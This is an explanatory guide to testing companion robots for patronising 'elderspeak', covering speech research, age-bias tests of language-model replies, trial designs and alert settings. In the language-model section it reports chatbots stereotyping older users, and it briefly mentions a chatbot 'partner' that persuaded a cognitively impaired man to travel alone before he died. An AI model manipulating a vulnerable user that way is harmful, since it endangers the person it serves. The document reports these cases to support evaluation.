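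Friedland and colleagues asked the 45 patients how they would feel as the patient in the elderspeak video, and classed 34 of them as feeling infantilised or put down. One recalled a nurse calling them "my princess" the week before. Many did not find elderspeak warm. Nine said they preferred neutral speech because it was friendlier, and ten called the relationship in the elderspeak video cold or inappropriate. But some patients also criticised neutral speech, and a robot's designer should take this seriously. One found the nurse "a bit sterile" and another thought the lines sounded rehearsed.

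Elderspeak can also lower other people's opinion of the person addressed. In Balsis and Carpenter's (2005) *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, 188 observers judged people addressed in elderspeak to be less able and in a worse mood. If the same is true when a machine is speaking, a robot that says "Good girl!" in front of the neighbours damages its owner's dignity of identity even if she has stopped noticing it.

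Whether such language offends depends partly on custom and familiarity. Several Halle patients said that "my dear" would be fine from a nurse they had known for a long time, and one pointed out that people in the region say it to everyone. Felipe Agudelo, who teaches health communication in Boston, told KFF Health News that his mother in Colombia takes no offense when a health worker asks her to take her "pastillita" (little pill). *Words and Language Matter* (Alsaba, Hullick and colleagues, 2026) advises health workers to use a person's name or preferred form of address. A robot can ask for this preference during set-up, and a pet name such as "love" is acceptable if the person chooses it.

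### Resistance to care

People with dementia often cannot fill in a rating scale, but their behaviour gives some evidence of how speech affects them. Williams, Herman and Gajewski found that the probability of a resident resisting care was 0.55 after staff used elderspeak and 0.26 after normal adult talk. HealthDay reports that the researchers filmed 20 nursing home residents during activities such as bathing and dressing, and that the probability was 0.36 when staff were silent.

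Staff may also use baby talk when a resident is already having a bad morning, so the comparison alone does not prove that the speech caused the resistance. A trial gives better evidence. In *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care*, Williams, Perkhounkova and Herman randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to communication training or a control group. Shaw and Gordon report that elderspeak fell by 13.6 percentage points after training and resistance by 15.3. Resistance also fell most where elderspeak had fallen most.

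Hospital patients showed a similar pattern. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, studied 88 care encounters and found that when the share of elderspeak in staff speech was 15 percentage points lower, the odds of a patient rejecting care were 62 per cent lower. A one-unit drop in pain had about the same effect, so pain, rather than the robot's voice, may explain some refusals.

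In these studies, caregivers washed, dressed and treated people, which companion robots do not do. A resident may resist a patronising nurse because she cannot get away while the nurse is handling her. She might ignore a patronising robot or push it away. Still, a robot that prompts her to wash or drink could fail to persuade her if its tone is patronising.

### When simpler speech helps

Some older owners would miss much of what a robot said if it spoke to them exactly as it speaks to people of thirty. García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, objects to rejecting elderspeak wholesale because some of its features help people understand. García argues that speech becomes patronising when cues occur together, above all when an exaggerated tone accompanies the rest. Listeners take a short sentence as help with the task when the voice is neutral, but as a sign that the speaker thinks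 they are incapable when the voice is sing-song.

Shaw and Gordon describe 1999 experiments by Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden that support part of this. Older adults followed spoken directions better when the sentences were shorter and less complex, and also when the speaker repeated instructions and checked understanding. Exaggerated prosody did not help, and adding it to the simpler sentences removed their benefit. In another experiment, older adults who heard high, loud, slow speech did worse on a block puzzle and produced more of the stress hormone cortisol.

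García's account of why this happens rests partly on untested hypotheses. The evidence also conflicts on some points. A few studies found that older listeners liked exaggerated intonation, and others found that somewhat slower speech with stress on key words improved recall. Shaw and Gordon think the recall studies used ordinary careful speech, the kind adults use with each other in a noisy room. If they are right, a robot may slow down a little but should not stretch its vowels.

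García suggests that slowing down may work better than simplifying vocabulary for healthy older people, because they know more words than younger adults but take longer to process them. A robot should therefore say, at an easy pace, "Your appointment with the cardiologist is at two" rather than "The heart doctor wants to see you!"

How a robot should speak to someone with dementia depends on the stage. In the early stages, people usually still notice social meaning, so a sing-song voice or a collective "we" may feel like a threat to their autonomy even when shorter sentences help. Later, they lose vocabulary and process language more slowly, so they need slower speech and easier words. García thinks that people with severe dementia may come to need directive phrasing, repeated prompts and even a livelier tone to hold their attention or start an action, and that they may be less sensitive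 to being talked down to.

The advice on tone is the weakest part. Shaw and Gordon cite a study in which people with dementia understood less when caregivers' pitch varied more, and the residents who resisted care in Williams's research also had dementia. Baby talk is still infantilising when the person no longer notices it. For someone with advanced dementia, a sensible setting would use an adult voice, her name and one short instruction at a time, repeated as often as she needs, as in "Anna, your tea is on the table." If she responds only to a brighter tone, her carers can use it to get a response and check again after a few months. *Elderspeak revisited*, a study of French and Chinese nursing homes, similarly reports in its preliminary findings that repetition and simple phrasing help when staff fit them to what each resident can follow.

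### Do the findings apply to robots?

The ratings and the studies of resistance all concern human speakers. There appears to be no published study of how older adults rate the Iowa features in a robot's speech, and Yamamoto and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research on conversation between older adults and robots was still insufficient.

Infantilising speech such as "my princess" might offend less coming from a robot, because part of the offence is what it reveals about the nurse's opinion of the patient, and a machine has no opinion of its owner. It might also offend more, because a nurse who sees a patient wince can stop, while a scripted robot repeats the line at eight every morning. Some Halle patients objected to familiarity from a stranger, and a new robot is also a stranger. A childlike doll such as Hyodol has a high voice because it plays a grandchild, not because it is treating its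 owner as a child. Checkers should therefore judge such a doll mainly by its words.

The closest research on a device shows how easily polite wording can become elderspeak. For *Polite or Direct?*, Hu, Qu and colleagues (2022) wrote two versions of a smart display's lines for older adults, and 15 people used each version at home for five days. The polite version drew on a theory of politeness in which speakers include the listener, soften requests and show appreciation. It used "let's", "just", "Well done" and "Fantastic", which would count as collectives, minimisers and possibly exaggerated praise under the Iowa scheme. Hu and colleagues found that people differed, and sorted users into four types by whether they were socially or practically minded and whether they liked to lead or follow. Some older adults may therefore enjoy lines that a strict coder would delete, which is a reason to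 let the owner choose between styles.

A Japanese project shows that designers can adapt speech to older users without babying them. *Hospitable Travel Agent Dialogue Robot* (2022) describes an android that used more polite language with customers aged 40 and over. With those over 60, it also spoke more slowly and at a lower pitch to make its synthetic voice easier to understand. But it adjusted to age rather than hearing, so customers over 60 who heard well also got the slower speech.

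### Age stereotypes in language models

If a language model writes a robot's replies, nobody can read them all in advance. Recent studies suggest that a user's stated age can change those replies. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, interviewed five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, about fictional users. The chatbots often gave a disclaimer about bias instead of guessing a user's gender, but readily guessed ages. They offered younger users "tips" and exploration, and older users "assistance", simplification and health guidance.

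Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, analysed 594 stories written by three language models. The title comes from a story that praises its heroine in terms few people would use for a woman of thirty. A younger character helped the protagonist in about 55 per cent of the stories about older adults, and someone of the same age did so in 8 per cent. Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46 per cent of stories and younger ones in 57 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In one story, a smart refrigerator locks an older person's protein drawer "for your protection".

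These stereotypes are hard to catch with a list of banned words. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) found assumptions about poor technology skills and decline even in replies with no explicit bias. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), adding the speakers' ages to a scenario brought the pet names "honey", "kid" and "my dear" into some replies, where an older person was addressing a younger one. These examples were the three that had changed most, so they don't show how often this happens.

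A result from one model may not hold for another. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) compared persuasive texts for different age groups and found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 were most directive towards people aged 45 to 64, while Mistral-Large-2.1 was most directive towards seniors. Newer models have since replaced several of those in these studies, and none of the studies sampled what a robot says to its owner. A manufacturer therefore has to test the model inside its own product.

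However, age may change the facts and warnings in a robot's reply, though it should not change how respectful the wording is or who gets to decide. *GrandGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark of 10,404 labelled prompts and responses, expects chatbots to recognise risks that particularly affect older people and to suggest safer alternatives. It cites a cognitively impaired man of 76 who died after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. If a user asks about borrowing a sleeping tablet, a warning about falls is more useful at 80 than at 40. But if an 80-year-old woman asks how to transfer money, her age does not justify telling her to get her son to do it.

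### The procedure

1. **Collect the lines.** For a scripted robot, take every line, including error messages and alarms. For a language model, write about 20 ordinary requests, such as small talk, a missed pill, a question about the phone and a refusal to exercise. Run each one ten times with the manufacturer's own instructions to the model in place, because the wording varies from one run to the next.
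2. **Change only the age.** Repeat every request with "I am 80" replaced by "I am 40". Keep the health problems, name and wording the same, or the test will measure those too. Add a run with no stated age, since the manufacturer's instructions may already describe the user as elderly.
3. **Code the text.** Shuffle the replies and hide the ages. Two people then mark the Iowa features in each reply without consulting each other. At least one should be an older adult who shares the users' language and customs. They should also note whether the reply offers unrequested help, hands the decision to a relative, or treats something ordinary as an achievement.
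4. **Check the voice separately.** A transcript cannot show a sing-song tone, so record the robot and have people listen. Untrained listeners are unreliable here: Shaw and Gordon report agreement on vocal quality as low as 29 per cent, although extensive training has raised agreement on prosody above 90 per cent.
5. **Correct and repeat.** Run the test again after each rewrite and each update to the model or the voice.

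For the fourth step, software can measure pitch, pitch range, speed, pauses and loudness. Baker, Bobb and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring speech accommodation for older adults*, list higher pitch, a louder voice and slower speech among the usual changes that younger adults make when speaking to older adults. But measurements have often missed differences that listeners hear, and no agreed figure separates clear speech from baby talk. The measurements are most useful for comparing two settings of the same voice.

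### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to test a talking robot that has 60 scripted reminders and uses a language model for conversation. All the figures here are invented.

Coder A finds at least one feature in 14 of the 60 reminders and coder B in 12. Both flag the same ten reminders and neither flags 44, so they agree on 54 of the 60, or 90 per cent. Because most reminders have none of the features, coders flagging at these rates would agree 66 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.71. That is good enough to continue. If kappa had been 0.3, the coders would have needed to go over the definitions and start again.

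They discuss the six disputed lines and decide that three contain elderspeak, which brings the total to 13. A writer can fix 13 lines in an afternoon, so a script passes only if it contains no elderspeak, apart from emergency orders. For example, "Let's take our pill now, sweetie!" becomes "It's eight o'clock. Your blood pressure tablet is due."

Sending the language model 20 requests ten times each produces 200 replies at each age. The company sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

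| | First run | After new instructions to the model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the 80-year-old with any feature | 30 of 200 (15%) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 5% or less |
| Replies to the 40-year-old with any feature | 8 of 200 (4%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 5% or less |
| Gap between the ages | 11 points | 0.5 points | 5 points or less |
| Replies with two or more features, or an unwanted pet name, at either age | 9 | 1 | 0 |

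The company needs both the totals and the gap, because a robot that called everybody "sweetie" would have no gap. It allows a gap of 5 points because chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 with this many replies. The last row follows García's argument that combinations do the most harm. It is the row the robot still fails, with "Let's just finish our tea, dear." The engineers add a filter that blocks pet names unless the owner has chosen one, then run a fresh sample.

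Six older listeners hear ten neutral reminders in both the factory "cheerful" voice and a plainer one. Five say the cheerful voice sounds as if it were talking to a child, and its pitch range, measured with software, is nearly twice as wide. The company makes the plainer voice the default and gives owners controls for speed and volume.

Even if the next sample of 200 replies contains no bad ones, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, and an owner who hears 30 replies a day could then get a bad one about every two days. Giving her a simple way to mark replies she dislikes and, with her permission, sending them to the company would catch some of the bad replies that the sample missed.

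## Testing whether the robot makes someone feel patronised

A robot may embarrass its owner even if everything it says would suit an adult. Relatives or care staff can check whether it does for one person in about five weeks, but a manufacturer, or a chain of care homes about to order two hundred robotic cats, has to compare groups of people. The best model for that comparison is a large Australian trial of Paro, the robotic seal, although nobody in that trial measured dignity.

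### The Australian trial

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes instead of individual residents, because people who share a lounge would have seen and handled each other's seals. Nine homes received Paro, nine continued their usual care, and ten received a plush toy version of Paro with its robotic features disabled.

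A research assistant handed each resident the seal or the toy three afternoons a week for ten weeks, using the same introductory script every time, and collected it 15 minutes later. Nobody stayed to help. In earlier studies someone had always stayed, so it was hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the helper.

The assistants filmed every resident for half an hour on five occasions, the first before the sessions began and the last five weeks after they ended. Trained coders then timed how long each person looked at the object, talked, or showed emotions such as pleasure and anger. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire.

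After ten weeks, residents looked at the moving Paro seal for longer than at the plush one, with an effect size of 0.61 (on the paper's scale, 0.2 is small and 0.6 is medium). They also talked slightly more (0.29). They showed a little more pleasure than residents in usual care (0.20) and were a little less agitated on film (0.12), but Paro did not do significantly better than the plush toy on either measure. The staff's questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short.

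That advice is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't show whether either object embarrassed anyone. Nobody asked the residents whether they felt patronised, and many could probably not have answered a long questionnaire, since they averaged about 7 out of 30 on a test of thinking and memory. Nobody recorded how staff spoke to them either, and the scripted introduction kept staff largely uninvolved. The result therefore applies to a seal that a stranger politely hands over, and residents may react quite differently when a hurried aide drops one into their lap.

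If holding a cuddly animal makes a man feel foolish, he will feel foolish with both the robot and the plush seal, so a trial that compares only those two will find no difference.

The researchers asked for each resident's verbal assent at every session, which could have helped show whether the robot made anyone feel patronised. The Paro group received 25.8 of 30 sessions on average and the plush group 24.1, but the paper does not separate sessions missed through refusal from those missed through illness or outings. Recording each refusal, with what the person said or did, would have taken little extra work.

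The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists the scales that researchers used in other trials to measure depression, agitation, anxiety, apathy, loneliness, wandering and quality of life, but none that measures dignity.

### Four instruments

On the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale (PIADS), users rate how a device affects 26 aspects of their lives, from −3 (maximum negative impact) to +3 (maximum positive impact). The American rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab groups the items into competence, adaptability and self-esteem. The eight self-esteem items include embarrassment, frustration and sense of control. *Assistive Technology Needs and Measurement of the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Technologies*, a study with older Hispanic people, describes the scale as sensitive to a device's stigma and apparently able to predict whether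 people will abandon the device.

The scale's weakness is that users' scores are usually averaged within each heading, which can hide embarrassment. Suppose a woman gives her robotic cat +1 on seven of the self-esteem items and the worst possible score, −3, on embarrassment. Her average is (7 − 3) ÷ 8 = +0.5, which looks like a mild success. Anyone who uses the scale for this purpose should report the embarrassment item separately.

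Dosso, Kailley and colleagues (2023), in *Older adult perspectives on emotion and stigma in social robots*, used the PIADS with a pet-like robot called MiRo. Their 44 participants were 25 older adults, 17 care partners and two people with dementia. The older adults and the care partners averaged above zero on self-esteem, but both people with dementia scored below zero. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but an average of all 44 would have hidden their scores. Participants had seen only a video of just over a minute and a live demonstration of about the same length, so their scores show what they expected of the robot, not what living with it would be like.

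The Patient Dignity Inventory comes from palliative care in Canada. It has 25 items, each scored from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem), covering problems such as feeling worthless, losing control of one's life and not being treated with respect. Of the four instruments, it comes closest to measuring dignity of identity, but it does not identify what caused a problem. If a man's score worsens while he has a robotic dog, the cause could be the dog, his arthritis or a new roommate. Many of the items are also written for people who are seriously ill. It would be odd, for example, to ask a healthy 72-year-old woman about unfinished business in her life because her son has bought her a companion robot.

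Dementia Care Mapping grew out of Tom Kitwood's work at the University of Bradford. A trained observer sits in a shared room for several hours and notes every five minutes what each resident is doing and how content and engaged they seem. The observer also records whenever staff undermine a resident as a person, using a list of 17 such acts that includes infantilisation, mockery and ignoring someone. This is the only one of the four instruments that detects infantilisation the resident does not notice. It does not cover bedrooms and bathrooms, where much of the baby talk probably happens, and staff may behave better while being observed. The codes describe human staff, so observers would need an extra rule for a robot that says "Good girl!"

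Moyle and colleagues coded observed emotion and engagement. This method works for people who cannot answer questions, and the coders agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95). But the emotion codes were pleasure, anger, anxiety or fear, sadness, and a neutral state, with none for embarrassment. A resident who smiles politely at the robotic seal may count as pleased, and one who stares at it in disbelief counts as visually engaged.

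| Instrument | Who supplies the information | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale | The user | Embarrassment and loss of control linked to the device | How others treat her; people who cannot handle abstract questions |
| Patient Dignity Inventory | The user | Damaged self-respect and lack of respect from others | Whether the robot is the cause |
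| Dementia Care Mapping | A trained observer | Staff infantilising a resident, whether or not she minds | Private feelings and private rooms |
| Observed emotion and engagement | Coders watching people or film | Pleasure, distress, attention | Embarrassment, politeness, the meaning of a smile |

There appears to be no published validation of any of the four as a measure of feeling patronised by a companion robot. Researchers have used the PIADS with robots, including a gait-training machine in *Motor and psychosocial impact of robot-assisted gait training*, but this does not validate the scale for this purpose, and a walking machine is unlikely to seem childish. The high agreement among Moyle's coders shows that they could apply their codes consistently to films of people with Paro, but it does not show that the codes would detect humiliation.

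By mid-2023 researchers had published validation work on 27 questionnaires for social and domestic robots, covering topics such as trust, anxiety and acceptance. None had been tested for whether its score changes when a person's feelings change, and a before-and-after trial depends on that sensitivity. Until this is tested, asking a few well-chosen questions and simply counting what people do is as defensible as using any of these scales, and much easier for a family.

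### How to ask

People soften their answers for someone who has just given them a present, so the interviewer should have no connection with the robot. A daughter who bought it, an aide who brings it round and a researcher who runs the sessions are all poor choices. A volunteer or a friend from church would be better, and should say at the start that nobody will be offended by the answers.

Asking "Do you feel patronised?" straight away invites a polite no. It also plants the idea, as the printed list seems to have done with the gallery visitors. It is better to begin with questions that let the person raise the subject:

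- "What do you make of this?"
- "Who do you think it's for?"
- "If a friend came to tea, would you leave it out or put it away? Why?"
- "This afternoon, would you rather have this, the radio, or neither?"
- "Has anyone talked to you differently since it came?"
- "Some people find these childish and some don't. What do you think?"

Asked who the robot is for, a person may answer that it would suit somebody needier. The question about the friend resembles one that Dosso and colleagues put to their participants, who considered whether they would bring out a robot in front of other people at home or in a coffee shop. Some were keen to show it off, while one said, "I will not bring MiRo". People had different reasons for saying no. One thought the robot was not yet sophisticated enough, and another would have to be interested in it first. The "Why?" is essential because a refusal is evidence of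 embarrassment only if the reason concerns how the person would look.

It can also make sense to ask directly. In *Exploratory Research With a Health Consumer Group on Social Robot Use*, Sadler, Khan and colleagues asked five members of an Australian health consumer panel, aged 66 to 73, how to do research on robots with older people. The panel favoured direct questions in face-to-face interviews. People who are used to advising researchers may be more outspoken than the average care home resident, but they have a point, because an interviewer who only hints at the subject can be patronising too. The last question in the list is direct. It comes at the end so that it can't influence the other answers, and it mentions both opinions so that neither seems rude.

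For someone with dementia, the interviewer should ask while the robot is in view and offer two choices at a time. Repeating the question on another day with the choices reversed helps show whether she has a preference or is picking the last option she heard. If she cannot answer, the observer has to rely on signs of assent or dissent.

The panel also suggested involving relatives and health professionals. They can reassure a nervous participant, but a mother may not want to call the robotic cat silly in front of the son who paid for it. Interviewers should speak to relatives separately from the participant and record their answers on a separate sheet. If a mother rates the robotic seal 1 on a scale from 1 (not at all childish) to 5 (very childish) and her son rates it 5, the average of 3 reflects neither person's opinion.

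Asking only relatives misses even more. Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) describes a pilot trial with 50 pairs of older people and caregivers. Half of the older people chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy, and the rest received one when the trial finished. Over four weeks, caregivers' ratings of the older people's positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9 for those with pets and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 for the others. The caregivers also said that the older people showed their pets to others, which is encouraging, since few people show off something that embarrasses them. But the researchers didn't ask the older people themselves, so they would have missed anyone who felt patronised and kept quiet.

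### A five-week trial for one person

A caregiver can use the main ideas of the Paro trial without the statistics. She can compare the same person with and without the robot, at the same time of day, and write down beforehand what would make her stop using it.

| Week | What happens | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No robot | One 15-minute observation a day when the person is alone, and one when she has company |
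| 2 | Introduction, always beside another activity she might choose | Whether she accepts, refuses or ignores it, and what she says |
| 3 and 4 | The robot stays within reach | The same two daily observations as in week 1 |
| 5 | The robot goes away, with her agreement if she can give it | The same two daily observations, and whether she asks for it |

For each observation, the observer answers four yes-or-no questions. Did the older person use the robot without prompting? Did she hide it, apologise for it or push it away? Did anyone speak to her as they would to a child, with pet names, nursery words or sing-song praise? Did she seem content? The observer can also note what she was doing, to show whether the robot has replaced an activity such as her crossword or time she used to spend doing nothing.

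The test includes observations in company because people often feel embarrassed only when others are present. Watching the retired engineer only when he was alone would have missed the problem, and watching him only with visitors would have suggested that he disliked the cat.

Week 1 provides a baseline. Staff may have been calling a resident "poppet" for years, and without that record her family might blame the robot. Removing the robot in week 5 shows whether she misses it and whether people go back to speaking to her as they did before. If this distresses her, the caregiver should return the robot at once and treat her distress as evidence that she wants it. Moyle and colleagues saw some residents become angry when the assistant took Paro away.

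The caregiver should not decide based on the first few days. In the Australian films, pleasure rose more than twice as much during sessions with Paro in week 1 as in week 10. Someone who is delighted by a robot in the first week can lose interest by the third month, so a caregiver who decides to keep it should check again after about ten weeks.

These rules, agreed and written down before week 1, would cover most cases.

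| What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|
| She says that the robot is childish or insulting | Stop, and do not offer it again unless she asks |
| She refuses it or shows dissent on three separate days | Stop |
| She enjoys it alone but hides it from visitors | Keep it for private use, and do not mention it in front of others |
| People speak to her as a child at least twice as often when the robot is there | Correct the people, then observe for two more weeks |
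| She prefers the other activity and does not miss the robot in week 5 | Give it back |
| She uses it freely, and nobody talks down to her | Keep it, and check again after ten weeks |

Setting the rules before the test keeps the family's hopes from distorting how they read the person's reactions. A son who has spent a thousand pounds on a robot will find reasons to discount a grimace, while a daughter who hated the idea may see grimaces that aren't there. It also helps if each of them says beforehand what result would change their mind.

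Joan, a hypothetical 86-year-old resident with moderate dementia, tries a robotic dog. When she is with other people, someone speaks to her as if she were a child in 3 of 14 observations in weeks 1 and 5, without the dog, and in 8 of 14 in weeks 3 and 4, with it. When she is alone, she seems content in 11 of 14 observations with the dog and 6 of 14 without it. She never hides the dog, and tells a volunteer that it's "good company".

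Joan does not feel patronised, but she is being infantilised, mostly by two aides who praise her for "looking after doggy". Under the fourth rule, the manager speaks to the aides and the dog stays. Over the next two weeks, childish speech occurs in 2 of 14 observations. A gap as large as 3 against 8 would arise by chance about one time in eight, which is too often to meet a scientific standard of evidence. But the manager can reasonably act on it, because asking aides to speak to Joan as an adult does no harm if the suspicion is wrong. She would need better evidence before taking away a dog that Joan enjoys.

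Someone who lives alone and has no dementia can run the trial herself. She chooses the week when the robot goes into the cupboard, and her family should not observe her without telling her. The most revealing question to ask her at the end is whether she wants to take it out again. A different test is needed to find out whether she can still manage her pills and appointments without it.

### What a few complaints can show

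The two complaints among the 36 Canadian residents who met Lovot give a complaint rate of 5.6 per cent, but a group this small could easily produce two complaints even if the true rate were much lower or higher. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

The exact method uses trial and error to find the lowest and highest plausible rates. If the true rate were 0.7 per cent, two or more of 36 people would complain only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 18.7 per cent, two or fewer would complain only 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, so a care home with 100 similar residents might have anywhere from one to nearly twenty who feel patronised.

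Even this wide interval is valid only if all 36 residents were asked, which Hung and colleagues do not report. They recommend more systematic data collection. Dividing by everyone who met the robot counts residents who said nothing as approving of it. If only 12 residents had had a real chance to object, two complaints would be 16.7 per cent, with an interval from about 2 to 48 per cent.

Hearing no complaints can also mislead. If one resident in ten felt humiliated, the chance that 30 randomly chosen residents would include none of them is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. A true rate of about 10 per cent is therefore unlikely but possible even if none of the 30 complains. When nobody complains, dividing 3 by the number of people asked gives a rough upper limit for the true rate. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, researchers would have to ask about 60 people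 and hear no complaints.

Averages can also hide a minority who respond badly. Suppose 60 residents rate a robot's effect on their self-respect from −3 to +3, and 54 give it +1 while six give it −3. The average is (54 − 18) ÷ 60 = +0.6, so researchers could truthfully report that the robot improved self-respect, even though one resident in ten gave it the worst possible score.

Something similar happened with anger in the Australian trial. In week 5, anger rose by an average of 1.11 points during sessions with Paro and barely changed in usual care, but individual scores in the Paro group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.12. Moyle and colleagues went back to the films and found that a small group of residents had pushed the average up. Some were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, others because fellow residents kept handling it or because the assistant took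 it away. The average therefore combined people who did not want the seal at that moment with people who wanted to keep it.

Moyle seems to have recognised the problem. According to *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a later paper examined the films of five participants from the trial to show how differently people could respond to Paro. A report on any robot should also show this variation by giving the number of people who got worse, and by how much, beside every average.

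### Comparing a product with other things to do

A manufacturer that wants to know whether its robotic cat makes people feel patronised should compare four groups, using Moyle's design with an adult activity added.

| Group | What it receives | What the comparison with the robot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The cat, switched on | |
| Plush toy | The same cat with its electronics disabled | Whether movement and sound make matters better or worse |
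| Adult activity | A reading group, music or cards, for the same time and with as much attention | Whether people feel more like children with a cat than with something plainly meant for adults |
| Usual care | Nothing new | How often people feel patronised anyway |

Most trials don't compare the robot with an adult activity, although there are models for doing so. *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment*, a review, describes an earlier crossover trial by Moyle's team in which 17 nursing home residents with dementia took part in supervised groups with Paro and in a reading activity, in random order. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes and took place three times a week for five weeks. *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood*, a protocol for a trial with 40 older Chinese people with dementia,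 compares Paro with psychosocial activities. It also plans to record impressions of each treatment, which could include complaints about childishness.

By contrast, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared people in Japanese group homes who had Paro for an hour once a week with others who had it three times a week. The researchers left out a group without the robot because so many studies already supported Paro. That design is reasonable for testing how much Paro to give, but it could not detect discomfort that begins as soon as the robot seal is introduced.

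A crossover trial needs fewer people because each participant serves as her own comparison. It suits questions about preference, but people who try every option can guess what the researchers are comparing, as the patients who watched paired videos of nurses' speech probably did. Staff who start cooing at a resident when she has the robotic seal may also keep doing it when she moves on to the reading group. Randomly assigning whole homes avoids this spillover but requires many more homes.

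Residents of the same home resemble each other, especially if they share a manager who tolerates baby talk, so a sample from a few homes is less informative than its size suggests. In the Australian trial, about 6.8 per cent of the variation in scores on the staff-completed questionnaire was between homes. With 15 residents in each home, that would multiply the variance of an estimate by 1 + 14 × 0.068, or nearly two. Sixty residents would then give about as much information as 31 people from separate homes.

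Such a trial would be more reliable if the researchers recorded everyone who declined to take part and asked why. Ordinary staff should introduce the cat in at least some of the homes, because a stranger following a script cannot show what an aide would say. People who code staff speech should work from transcripts with the words "cat" and "toy" removed, so that they cannot guess which group a resident was in. Separate listeners can judge the tone.

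At the end, an independent interviewer asks every resident who can answer, in all four groups, whether anything that week made them feel treated like a child. The question also works for residents who received nothing new. Suppose 60 residents in each group answer, with these invented results.

| Group | Felt treated like a child | Rate | 95% interval, ignoring differences between homes |
|---|---|---|---|
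| Robot | 9 of 60 | 15% | 7% to 27% |
| Plush toy | 8 of 60 | 13% | 6% to 25% |
| Adult activity | 2 of 60 | 3% | 0.4% to 12% |
| Usual care | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1% to 14% |

Both cats were much more likely than the adult activity, a reading group, to make people feel like children. A trial comparing only the robot (15 per cent) with the plush toy (13 per cent) would have missed this. The likely cause is the object or the way staff hand it over, so improving the purr would not help. The gap between 9 and 2 residents is on the edge of what chance could produce, and the evidence is weaker still because residents of the same home tend to be similar. The company should treat the result as a warning and run a second trial with a new introduction or a plainer design.

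### Results that should stop use

If a resident clearly says, even once, that the robotic cat makes her feel like a baby, staff should take it away that day, however much the other 59 residents enjoy theirs. Their pleasure does not compensate her. Her complaint is not a reason to take cats from residents who want them.

Whoever runs a trial also needs a rule for stopping or pausing it early. One workable rule is to pause if 4 or more of the first 20 residents with the robot report feeling treated like a child. If the true rate is only 5 per cent, the trial would pause by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 25 per cent, it would pause about 77 per cent of the time. During the pause, the team can find out what residents object to, which may be the way one aide presents the robotic cat.

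At the end of the test, the company could set a limit of 10 percentage points on the gap between the robot and the adult activity. The robot in the example exceeds it, with 15 per cent against 3. The limit is a matter of judgement, and a panel of older people would be better placed to set it than the company's engineers. A robot that only entertains should probably have a stricter limit than one that relieves severe distress, because people can easily find other entertainment.

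If there are few complaints but observers find more baby talk in the robot group, the manufacturer should not claim that the robot preserves dignity. Homes could keep using it while they train staff, but they should stop offering it wherever the baby talk persists after training. They should decide more carefully for residents who enjoy the robot, because withdrawing it would penalise them for how staff behave. A manager could let these residents keep it and reassign any aide who won't stop using baby talk.

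## Setting alerts so that people keep paying attention

Many companion robots send automatic alerts to their owners, relatives or care workers when something may be wrong. An alert helps only if somebody notices it, believes it and acts on it. An older woman who is fond of her robot and never feels patronised by it may still be in danger if nobody responds. Poor settings make a response less likely, and can also leave an adult feeling supervised like a child.

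### What a Hyodol doll sends, and to whom

South Korean authorities give care devices to older people who live alone partly because of "lonely deaths", in which someone dies at home and nobody notices for a long time. Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports more than 3,920 such deaths in 2024, the most since records began in 2017.

*The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024) draws on fieldwork with caregivers, welfare centres and owners of Hyodol, the doll that plays a grandchild. If a sensor in the doll's neck detects no movement for a while, the system notifies the registered caregivers. Their phone app marks each user green if she is active, red if someone should ring to check, and grey if the doll has lost its connection. At least three people typically monitor each user: the visiting caregiver, that caregiver's manager, and staff at the company. Caregivers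 can also "forward" access to relatives.

Many of the red marks are false alarms. The sensor stops working when the doll is upside down or covered by clothes, so a woman who has dropped a cardigan on it looks the same in the app as one who has collapsed. Somebody has to ring or visit to find out which has happened. The fieldworkers argue that it is better to have several people monitoring the app than one, because a manager can step in when a caregiver misses an alert.

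Other gaps remain even if more people have the app. Caregivers who leave notifications on receive them after working hours, but if they switch them off, there may be nobody monitoring the alerts. Government funding usually lasts two years. When it ends, some owners keep the disconnected doll and may not realise that it can no longer alert anyone.

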